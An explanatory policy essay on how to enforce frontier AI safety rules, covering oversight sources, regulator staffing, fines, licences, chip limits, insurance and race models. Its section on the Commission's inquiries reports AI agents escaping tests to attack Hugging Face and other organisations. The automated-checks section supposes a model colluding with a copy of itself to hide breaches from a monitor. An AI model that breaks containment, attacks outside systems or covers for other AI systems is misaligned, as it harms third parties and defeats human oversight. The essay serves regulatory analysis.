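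Whistleblowers can report only what they know and are willing to reveal. The AI Office has opened a channel for people who work with AI developers. SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical incidents. A Larkfield engineer who saw the capability team using a forbidden model would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report that someone has broken a law. The engineer would have a strong claim to protection if the waiting period were law, but a much weaker one if the practice was dangerous but legal.

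Cloud providers record who rented how many chips and for how long, and Larkfield can't rewrite those records itself. But a developer that owns its data centres has no cloud provider to report it, and one that rents can divide its work among several providers. If the law requires a report for any training run above 10²⁶ operations, a developer could split a run just above that threshold equally among three providers. Each would see about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations and report nothing. To detect such a run, the regulator would need reports at a lower threshold and the power to combine them. Some providers also have a financial interest in their customers. Amazon and Google, for example, both supply Anthropic with computing power and own shares in it.

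Several weak sources of information can add up to a strong one. If inspections, whistleblowers and cloud records each have an independent 30 percent chance of revealing a breach, the chance that at least one does is 66 percent (1 − 0.7³). But if the regulator replaces the whistleblowers and cloud records with two more teams that read Larkfield's internal logs, a single false log can mislead all three teams, and the chance stays close to 30 percent. A regulator with limited money should pay for at least one source the developer doesn't control before paying for a second check of the developer's records.

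### Depending on the companies

Most of the people best able to judge frontier models work for the companies that build them, and those companies pay far more than governments do. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with very low taxes, when technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn seven figures. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff also had to be EU citizens.

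In September 2025 the AI Office had just over 125 people and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. In July 2026 it had 145. The UK AI Security Institute, which has no law to enforce, had about 250 people by August 2025. It started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. It also paid above normal civil service rates and accepted most nationalities. At least two of the AI Office's staff had moved there.

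Rules on pay and hiring seem to be a bigger obstacle than money. If each employee cost €150,000 a year, the 160 that Pour Demain recommends would cost €24 million a year, about what Anthropic spent on compute every 11 hours in the second quarter of 2026. The Commission could hire faster by creating a separate pay scale for a few dozen technical posts and dropping the citizenship requirement for them.

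Better pay would also reduce the temptation to please a future employer. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a study of lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that those who later left for private law firms had generally pursued cases more aggressively, perhaps to show their skills. A ban on joining a regulated company for a year or two after leaving the agency would limit favours, but might also put off the engineers the agency most needs. A narrower rule could bar staff from decisions about a company they have applied to, and from working for any they have recently investigated.

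Private auditors depend on companies more directly when the companies pay them. The best evidence on how to reduce this dependence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The regulator assigned an auditor to each of these factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements.

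The new system made auditors 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Anthropic also suggested random assignment and a common fund in its June framework, then left them out of its October draft. The repeat measurements would be harder to copy for AI, because two teams testing the same model may disagree if one wrote better prompts, whereas a second engineer can simply put another probe in the same chimney. An AI regulator could at least have a second team rerun a random sample of the first team's tests from the same instructions.

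The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went further in certifying aircraft and let Boeing employees approve many aspects of new designs on its behalf. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 of these employees. Boeing knew more about its aircraft than the FAA did, and the FAA could not have hired enough engineers to do all the work itself.

This arrangement failed with the 737 MAX. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down, and during development made it much more powerful than it had first described. Key FAA officials did not know how much it had changed. In October 2018 and March 2019, two aircraft crashed after MCAS acted on false readings from a single sensor. The crashes killed 346 people. A congressional investigation found that 39 percent of the Boeing representatives who answered an internal survey in 2016 had felt undue pressure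 from the company.

An AI regulator with 38 safety staff will probably have to delegate too. The MAX suggests some conditions. Larkfield's employees might run tests, but the regulator should decide which ones matter most and run those itself. It should reconsider earlier decisions whenever a system becomes able to do more without human approval, as should have happened when MCAS was changed. And Larkfield should need the regulator's consent to dismiss or demote an employee who acts on the regulator's behalf.

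### Automated compliance checks

AI agents could also do many of the tasks that safety rules create. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) expects them to take over tasks such as attacking a model to find its weaknesses, running standard tests, writing transparency reports and answering a regulator's questions. People would still do physical tasks, such as guarding a data centre. The two lawyers say they are on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI, but they see falling compliance costs as a reason for the sides to disagree less.

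One proposal is an *automatability trigger*, under which a rule takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work at or below a set cost. This would help small companies, which find paperwork harder to afford. Suppose Larkfield would have to spend $8 million a year to prepare a detailed account of its compute, and the law sets the trigger at $1 million. If AI halves the cost every six months, the duty begins after 18 months.

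But if Larkfield's compute kept doubling every six months, it would grow eightfold in those 18 months, and its models would become much more capable. AI progress can make the danger more urgent while it lowers the cost of following a rule. A trigger therefore suits expensive duties that aren't very urgent, but it would be a poor way to time a rule against a model that could help someone make a weapon. Somebody also has to decide when AI has reached the cost that triggers the duty, and Larkfield would have a reason to argue that it hadn't.

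O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that a company's proper use of such tools could count as evidence of compliance. New York's hiring law shows the limits of this. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that performs the law's bias tests. Impact ratios are easy to calculate automatically, but they still ran into problems with the reliability of the data and with which groups the law covered. Testing tools also don't help when an employer has privately decided it needs no audit.

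Regulators would need automation of their own, and the main difficulty would be false alarms. Suppose Larkfield runs a million computing jobs in a quarter and 100 of them break the rules. The regulator's AI catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Officials would receive about 10,100 flagged jobs, fewer than 1 in 100 of them real breaches. At half an hour each, checking them would occupy 11 people full time. If the AI wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent, the checks would need just over one full-time person.

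The AI that does the checking also needs to be independent. If Larkfield's own model checks Larkfield's work, a flaw in its training could affect both the work and the check, and a model that was hiding something might overlook the same thing in a copy of itself. The regulator could use models from two other developers, plant some known breaches among the jobs, and measure how many each model finds. It could then estimate how much the AI was missing, which it could not do by counting flags alone.

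### The Commission's first inquiries

The AI Office's first enforcement test concerns two incidents that summer. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three other organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

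In October, Virkkunen said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether the companies run models in environments the models can't break out of. Virkkunen did not name the companies in public.

The inquiries had not become formal investigations by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings in December or possibly January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing both companies' replies. The Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU.

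The companies' best defence may be the AI Act's exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market, because both incidents happened during tests. Some lawyers argue that the exemption puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority. The exemption has a sensible purpose, since a university should not have to meet a commercial developer's duties every time it runs an experiment.

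One reply is that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, according to people familiar with the Commission's thinking who spoke to Bloomberg. The Act's wording partly supports this, because it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Another reply is that the exemption covers only the period before a model reaches the market. One of the two OpenAI models involved was Sol, then the company's flagship, which developers were already ranking against rival products that month. If Sol was on sale in the EU, a later test of it is harder to describe as pre-release work.

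The second argument would not apply to a model that had never left the company, and such models may be the most dangerous. If the first argument also failed, a developer could let an unreleased agent attack a European hospital without breaching the AI Act's safety duties, although other laws on hacking and negligence might apply. Legislators could require secure containment for tests of any model above the Act's compute threshold, whether or not its developer planned to sell it. This would close the gap without regulating ordinary research.

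The Commission might also settle. Christoph explains that if a company offers commitments to deal with a serious risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. OpenAI and Anthropic could, for instance, promise to let outside experts inspect their test environments and to report any escape within a day. Settling would probably improve safety sooner than a long court case, but it would leave the exemption untested, so the next developer to lose control of an agent during a test could rely on it again.

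## Making penalties large and credible enough

If the Commission finds that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the AI Act, it will have to decide how large the penalty should be. A company that treats fines as a business expense will keep breaking a rule as long as that is cheaper than following it.

### When a breach pays

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic arithmetic in 1968, in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach*. A firm that cares only about profit complies when

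*p* × *F* > *G*

where *G* is what the firm gains from the breach, *F* is the penalty and *p* is the chance that the firm will have to pay it. If Larkfield saves $100 million by skipping required safety tests and has a one in five chance of paying, the penalty has to exceed $500 million.

A company that breaks the rules is less likely to pay a fine than to get caught, because the regulator also has to prove its case and win any appeal. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT, but a court annulled the fine.

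Delay makes a penalty smaller in effect. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for fining model developers, gives the Commission five years from a breach to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. If Larkfield can earn 20 percent a year on its money, a $1 billion fine paid five years after the breach costs it only as much as a fine of about $400 million paid at the time of the breach.

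The gain is the hardest term to estimate, because it includes any lead over rivals as well as the money saved. If moving chips from alignment to capability research raises the value of a $300 billion company by 5 percent, the company gains $15 billion.

### The penalties on offer

| Law or bill | Breach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents, or failure to follow the developer's own safety framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
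| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Much the same as SB 53 | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (in force) | Breaking the Act's duties, or withholding information or access | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, banned uses (in force) | Any use banned by Article 5 | Up to 7 percent of turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher |
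| S. 2938 (US Senate bill) | Refusing to take part in federal testing, or releasing a model without doing so | At least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US bill) | Breaking or evading the bill's bans and pauses | Dissolution for companies, and up to 20 years in prison for individuals |

The state penalties are tiny for companies of this size. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1 million on compute about every 24 minutes. California's penalty clause (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*) and New York's (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*) both leave lawsuits to the attorney general. Neither specifies whether a breach that lasts a year counts as one violation or many.

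California and New York both considered much larger penalties. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that amendments cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million. New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10 percent of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a training run that cost $139 million, those caps would have been $13.9 million and $41.7 million.

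A developer can also avoid some of SB 53's penalties by promising less. Under the law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer can change its safety framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Larkfield could therefore revise a promise to test every model for six weeks if it no longer wanted to keep it.

The EU's percentage-based fines are more serious, but they depend on sales. *Chapter XII* of the AI Act limits a small company's fine for a banned use to the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount. A start-up with €10 million in turnover faces at most €700,000, and one that has raised billions but sold nothing appears to face a maximum of zero. The rule for general-purpose models has no such exception, so a developer without sales could owe €15 million.

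When national authorities set a fine for a banned use, they may consider what the company gained or saved by the breach, which is close to Becker's *G*. For general-purpose models, the factors listed in the European Commission's *Article 101* include the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, but not the gain. In either case, the fine can't exceed the maximum, however profitable the breach was.

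### A spending floor and a 3 percent fine

EU law contains no spending floor, but could fines of the size it allows enforce one? A floor of 25 percent of all compute would have cost Anthropic about $4.6 billion a year in extra safety compute, at its second-quarter rate. We can treat that amount as the gain from ignoring the floor for a year.

If the regulator were certain to catch the breach, a 3 percent fine would match the gain only for a company with turnover of about $153 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 corresponds to about $32.6 billion a year, and 3 percent of that is $977 million, roughly a fifth of the gain. The actual maximum fine would be lower, because the law uses the previous year's turnover and Anthropic is growing fast.

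With a 20 percent chance of detection, the fine would have to be $23 billion, about 70 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at the first-half rate. A fine capped at 3 percent of revenue could reach that amount only if the company had revenue of at least $767 billion, which is more than Walmart sells in a year. Alphabet, with revenue of $350 billion in 2024, would face a maximum fine of $10.5 billion, or an expected fine of $2.1 billion at the same chance of detection.

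A percentage cap also stays the same however long the breach lasts. A company that ignored the floor for three years would save $13.8 billion, but the maximum fine would rise only if its turnover did.

Daily fines solve that problem if the rate is high enough. To match a gain of $4.6 billion a year, the fine must be $12.6 million a day if detection is certain, or $63 million a day if the chance of detection is 20 percent. The minimum in S. 2938 is $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which is 8 percent of the gain. Anthropic took in about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so about 16 minutes of revenue would have covered each day's minimum fine. The bill sets no maximum, but a judge might hesitate to impose 63 times the minimum.

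Daily fines also need to run from the first day of the breach. If they start only when the regulator sends a warning, Larkfield can ignore the floor until the warning arrives, comply the next morning and keep the money it saved.

A better approach is to make the company do the alignment work it skipped, and fine it as well. US health insurers that spend too little on care already have to refund the shortfall. If Larkfield has to make up the missing $4.6 billion whenever it is caught, it complies when

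*p* × (*F* + 4.6) > 4.6

with *F* in billions of dollars. A fine of $977 million is then enough if the chance of detection is above 82 percent. That is a demanding figure, but one that auditors working inside the company might reach. At 20 percent detection, the fine would still have to exceed $18.4 billion. Larkfield would also keep whatever lead it had gained while the work was late, so the company should have to make up more than it missed.

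### What the arithmetic leaves out

Becker's condition treats a company as a single person who wants money. Reputation can make a penalty larger than the fine, but the effect depends on who was harmed. Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found in 2005 that companies caught breaking environmental rules lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so they seemed to lose little from damage to their reputations. In a 2008 study, Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin found that companies caught misstating their accounts lost about 7.5 times their legal penalties through damaged reputation.

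A shortfall in alignment spending looks more like pollution, since most of the danger falls on people who never deal with the company. Customers might even benefit if the company used the chips to serve them instead. But if Larkfield gave investors a false figure for its safety compute, they might reasonably doubt its other statements. Requiring developers to include their compute figures in their financial reports could therefore increase the penalty for lying, at little cost to the regulator.

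Managers have different incentives from the company. An executive who moves chips away from alignment may collect a bonus for the next model and leave before the company is fined. A prison sentence, unlike a fine, cannot be passed on to shareholders. After the Volkswagen emissions scandal, American courts sentenced an engineer to 40 months in prison and a manager to seven years.

Personal penalties work best when they punish something a prosecutor can prove. Since 2002, American executives have had to certify their companies' financial reports, and one who knowingly and wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. The bill from Sanders and Casar has the same maximum sentence, which they compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But under their bill, a prosecutor might have to persuade a jury that a model was superintelligent, which would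 be harder than proving that an executive signed a compute report knowing it was false.

Some companies have too few assets to pay the large penalties they might owe. Lawyers call such companies *judgment-proof*. For example, a developer worth $60 billion might have a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company can lose at most $60 billion, so its own expected loss is only $600 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

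In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which AI companies could survive an unexpected $20 billion bill. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, while OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on investors putting in more money. But Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 alone was eight times the annual figure Trout used.

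Trout concluded that the inability to pay was not the industry's main problem, despite having expected it to be. Trout does not think Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. The race for market share and founders' overconfidence seem to matter more. If that is right, larger fines will change these companies' behaviour less than Becker's arithmetic predicts, and a regulator will need sanctions that affect their position in the race.

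### Penalties too harsh to use

Raising *F* can also lower *p*, because officials and courts hesitate to use a penalty that seems disproportionate. If courts impose a $1 billion fine in one case in five, the expected penalty is $200 million. If they order the dissolution of a $60 billion company in one case in a thousand, the expected penalty is $60 million, so the fine deters more.

The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shows why prosecutors are cautious about convicting large companies. A jury convicted the firm in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron. The firm, which employed about 28,000 people in the United States, stopped auditing public companies and largely collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Prosecutors have since settled many cases against large companies without a conviction.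 In 2012, HSBC paid $1.9 billion to settle charges that included letting drug cartels launder money. The following year, Attorney General Eric Holder told the Senate that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute.

A company that supplies the government is even harder to punish. In 2025 the Justice Department agreed to drop its criminal case against Boeing, a major military contractor, over the 737 MAX. In return, Boeing agreed to pay or invest about $1.1 billion. A conviction could have put Boeing's military contracts at risk, though that may not have been the reason for the deal. Frontier developers also sell to governments, and SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's federal contract.

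Dissolving Larkfield would also be hard to justify if hospitals and banks run on its models, because the shutdown could do more immediate damage than the breach did. Courts are likely to want very strong evidence before dissolving a company or imprisoning someone, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. That standard is almost impossible to meet when experts disagree about whether a project was alignment or capability research.

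### Escalating step by step

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a way round this problem in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They pictured a regulator's sanctions as a pyramid, with persuasion and warnings at the wide base, fines and prosecutions higher up, and the loss of a licence at the top. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up when a company refuses to cooperate and moves back down when it complies. It seldom needs the harshest sanction, but companies cooperate at the bottom partly because they believe the regulator will move up if it has to.

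If Larkfield missed a 10 percent floor by one point, for example, the regulator might give it two weeks to correct the figure. If Larkfield still refused, the regulator would order it to make up the shortfall, then fine it, then ban it from adding chips, and finally halt its capability research. Each step is mild enough for a judge to approve after the last one has failed, so the threat is more believable than it would be under a law that allowed only a warning or dissolution.

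Braithwaite and Toni Makkai found some support for starting gently in a study of Australian nursing homes, where compliance improved after inspections in which managers felt trusted by the inspectors. But a nursing home can't gain billions of dollars by stalling. A developer that saves $4.6 billion a year by ignoring a spending floor would gain $383 million from each month of delay, or about $3.4 billion from nine months of warnings and meetings. The steps therefore need short deadlines, and the fines should cover the whole period of the breach.

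Starting at the bottom is also too slow when a model may be about to cause a catastrophe. In urgent cases, the European Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds on first examination that the developer has broken the AI Act and there is a risk of serious damage. A fine takes longer because the Commission must first give the developer its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to reply. The EU's highest court can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. It makes sense to require less proof for a temporary order than for a permanent penalty, because the regulator can lift the order if it was wrong.

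### Orders, licences and chips

An order to take a product off the market can cost a company far more than a fine. At Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, 11 days without sales would cost as much as the 3 percent fine, and 51 days as much as the $4.6 billion floor. But the order would have to cover every model, or customers could switch to an older one.

An order is weak if the penalty for ignoring it is small. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the fine for refusing has the same 3 percent cap. A developer with $30 billion in turnover, $6 billion of it from the EU, would risk a fine of up to $900 million by keeping its model on the EU market. It might do so anyway, unless the EU could also act against the companies that host and distribute the model.

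Withdrawing a model is a better penalty when the model is dangerous than when the company has missed a spending target. If Larkfield's chatbot is safe and the company has only underspent on alignment, withdrawing the chatbot needlessly punishes its customers. Pausing Larkfield's capability research for a month would set the company back against its competitors without interrupting its customers' service.

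A licence would put the burden of proof on the developer. But revoking a large developer's licence would be as drastic as dissolving the company, so a regulator needs milder penalties. A good model is the Federal Reserve's treatment of Wells Fargo, whose staff had opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. In 2018, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its existing size. Customers kept their accounts, and the bank had a strong reason to improve, but it took until 2025 to get the limit lifted.

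The U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would license the organisations that assess the largest developers, not the developers themselves. The Department of Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems in writing. If a verifier could earn an extra $5 million by being lenient, but would lose a business worth $50 million if the government found out, leniency would lose it money on average once the chance of discovery passed 10 percent.

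For developers, the closest equivalent to the limit on Wells Fargo is a limit on chips. Belfield proposes letting only companies that submit to oversight accumulate the large numbers of advanced chips needed for frontier training. Larkfield's compute doubles every six months, so a six-month ban on new chips would leave it with half the computing power it had planned. Existing customers would keep what they had, and no court would need to put a dollar value on the breach.

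A freeze on new chips is a weaker threat against a company that already owns plenty of chips or designs its own, as Google does. Like any limit on compute, it would also have to cover chips rented abroad, and it would become less effective as developers learned to train models with less compute. Still, for the next few years it is probably the most useful sanction between a fine and a shutdown, because new chips are what a frontier developer most wants.

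### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, whether or not it has broken a safety rule. It doesn't depend on a regulator discovering a breach, because the victims know they have been hurt. But a company that may not survive a catastrophe has little reason to fear the lawsuits afterward, and nobody can sue over a missed spending target that hasn't hurt anyone.

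Compulsory insurance is meant to make developers pay in advance for the risk of accidents that would bankrupt them. If the insurer raises the premium when a developer takes more risk, the developer pays for that risk every year instead of ignoring it. The government has to require the insurance because a company has no reason to insure against a bill it could never pay.

There is some evidence that bond requirements work. Judson Boomhower found in 2019 that after Texas required oil and gas producers to post bonds against the cost of cleaning up their wells, many of the smallest producers left the industry and environmental outcomes improved. Insurers can also pay for research that no single customer would fund, as American car insurers do through an institute that crash-tests vehicles.

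Insurance can also make companies more careless, because somebody else will pay for the damage. This problem is known as *moral hazard*. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, argues that insurance reduces harm only if companies take too little care without it and insurers can increase that care by more than moral hazard reduces it. Some insurers have failed to do so because they underpriced risks to win customers, or because they helped customers avoid liability by complying superficially and hiding information.

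Trout expects insurance to help most with rare, very large accidents that hurt outsiders, such as an AI model escaping during a test and committing major cybercrimes. Customers already push companies to avoid product faults, but nobody in the market represents outsiders. Insurance should also work better where developers owe compensation without proof of fault, because their lawyers then have less to dispute.

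These conditions are unlikely to arise on their own, so Trout recommends a narrow law requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, ideally a *mutual*, which its customers own together. Each developer would share the others' losses and so have a reason to care about their safety. The law would bar a developer from using an insurer that it owned alone, because this would transfer no risk to anyone else. A broad requirement covering everyday errors would work less well, since competing insurers could win business by scrutinising customers less.

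Insurance premiums are too small for insurance to replace a spending floor. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. At a premium of 2 to 3 percent, Trout's rough figure for insurance in general, that coverage would cost Larkfield $400 million to $600 million a year. Even if alignment research eliminated the insured risk, the saving would be at most 13 percent of the $4.6 billion floor. Human extinction is also uninsurable, although Trout expects work that prevents smaller catastrophes to also make extinction less likely.

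The insurer's strongest power would be to refuse cover. If a developer could not legally operate without a policy, the only insurer could demand working monitors, secure test environments or a minimum of alignment research before selling one, and would in effect be issuing licences. A developer it turned away would need a way to appeal, and the public would need assurance that an insurer owned by the developers was not approving all of them.

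## Competition between companies and countries

How much a company gains by breaking a safety rule depends largely on its competitors. If Larkfield were the only frontier developer, skipping required safety work could save it some money. If it had a close rival, skipping that work could also win it customers, so a penalty large enough to deter a monopolist may be too small to deter it.

Drug companies, like AI companies, profit from reaching the market first, but they don't usually compete by neglecting safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) attributes this to regulation, liability and market forces, which make established industries bear more of the cost of their own safety failures.

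### Two companies, then three

Suppose Larkfield and a rival, Ashdown, compete in a market worth $10 billion a year, and a law limits how fast both may develop new models. If both comply or both break the law, they split the market equally. If only one breaks it, that company's models improve faster and it takes $8 billion. But each violation also makes a disastrous accident more likely, which costs both companies an expected $2 billion each.

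Without enforcement, Larkfield earns $5 billion if both companies comply and $6 billion if it breaks the law alone. If Ashdown breaks the law, Larkfield earns nothing by complying and $1 billion by breaking it too. So Larkfield earns $1 billion more by breaking the law whatever Ashdown does, and Ashdown faces the same choice. Both break it and earn $1 billion each, although they would have earned $5 billion each if both had complied. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. A monopolist would already have the whole market, so breaking the law would cost it $2 billion and gain it nothing.

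If each company that breaks the law faces an expected penalty of $1.5 billion, such as a 50% chance of paying a $3 billion fine, complying becomes the better choice whatever the other company does. Both companies end up $4 billion better off than without enforcement, and neither pays a fine.

The last column of the table adds a foreign company that the law does not bind. It always develops at full speed, which costs each domestic company another $2 billion in expected harm. It takes $4 billion of the market if both domestic companies comply, but only $1 billion if either breaks the law. The domestic companies divide the rest in the same proportions as before.

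| What the domestic companies do | Larkfield's result without enforcement ($ billion) | With an expected penalty of $1.5 billion | With the same penalty and a foreign rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Only Larkfield breaks the law | 6 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Only Ashdown breaks the law | 0 | 0 | −2.2 |
| Both break the law | 1 | −0.5 | −3 |

With the foreign company in the market, Larkfield gains more by breaking the law alone, because it can take customers from two rivals instead of one. The breach is now worth $2.2 billion to Larkfield before any penalty, so an expected penalty of $1.5 billion no longer deters it, but one of $2.5 billion would.

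The law can still benefit the domestic companies. Each earns $1 billion if both comply, but would lose $1.5 billion if both broke the law without penalty. Complying costs each company $1.5 billion in sales but prevents two breaches that would each have cost it $2 billion. If a breach cost each company less than $0.75 billion, both would be better off without the law, because the lost sales would outweigh the harm avoided. A government would also have to count the harm to everyone else and any military value in keeping the lead.

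The law has to bind both domestic companies. If only Larkfield faced the penalty in the original two-company market, Ashdown would break the law, and Larkfield would comply and earn nothing.

### How much a common rule could achieve

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each of *n* teams has an ability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

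Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety level by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The reduction also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or at full safety if this is more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Halving the enmity removes the danger with two teams and reduces it to 60 percent with five.

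If only one team raised its safety level, it might lose to a less careful team. A law that required every team to meet the same higher level would lower all their scores equally, so the most able team would still win.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much more a common rule achieves than one company's restraint. In the model, three developers each choose what share of their compute to use for capability research. As in Gan's model of a single developer, full-speed development takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Finishing early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all three.

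A developer in this race accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of developers and *r* is the monthly discount rate, 0.0025. The prize makes up a share *π* of the industry's value, here one half, and *κ*, set at 0.075, measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds. For three developers, the required reduction is about 0.083. A rule that slows all three together leaves their odds unchanged, so for the industry as a whole a month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the hazard by only 0.0025.

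If one developer almost stops capability research, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. If a rule makes all three developers do the same, development takes 69 months and the risk falls to 6 percent. If the risk starts at 25 percent, the best common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent.

A spending floor reduces risk much less without a limit on capability research. If every developer must devote 25 percent of its compute to safety, all three put the remaining 75 percent into capability research, and the risk falls only to 53.6 percent. Adding a common limit on capability research lowers it to 4.1 percent. The developers in Gan's model ignore revenue from customers before the race ends, so real companies would probably shift less compute into research. The result still supports combining a spending floor with a cap on capability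 research, as California's SB 27 would.

### Where the models disagree

Limits on chips help in some models and do harm in others. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, consider companies that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. When the companies are identical, dearer compute makes a disaster less likely only if

*θ* > *α*/*β*

where *α* and *β* measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and *θ* measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. Suppose *α* and *β* are both one half, and every company doubles the compute it uses for each purpose. The odds that a company avoids causing a disaster rise by 19 percent if *θ* is 0.5 but fall by 29 percent if *θ* is 2. A tax on chips would therefore reduce the danger only if safety becomes much harder as models improve.

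Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when more companies divide the industry's resources, they spend more on speed and less on safety. Above a critical number, they race even though they expect the result to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. With fewer companies, giving each one more resources can make the race safer, because each has enough for both safety and speed. In that case, an industry-wide freeze on new chips could increase the danger. The economists suggest limiting the number of competitors or funding a cautious public project.

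They also find that if a company credibly commits to going slower, its rivals should slow down too. Gan is less optimistic because small steps by one of three developers don't change its rivals' speed, and could make them speed up if the prize were smaller.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies would slow down without any law requiring it. In their model, each company can develop at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety advances at a fixed speed *g*. A disaster can happen only when the leading company's capability is ahead of safety, and it ends both companies' profits. A company's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and falls at rate *β* with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous it is to keep racing.

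- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies cannot sustain a slowdown.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, constant racing is not stable, but pacing is.
- Between these values, both racing and pacing are stable.

When *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Between them, a law might only have to get both companies to slow down together, because neither would then gain by speeding up. Below 0.5, the law would need effective penalties for as long as it was in force. These companies count a disaster only as lost profit, so they may race even when the danger to everyone else would justify a limit.

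*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that rivals will race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. If that is right, a government can't expect growing danger to make companies restrain themselves.

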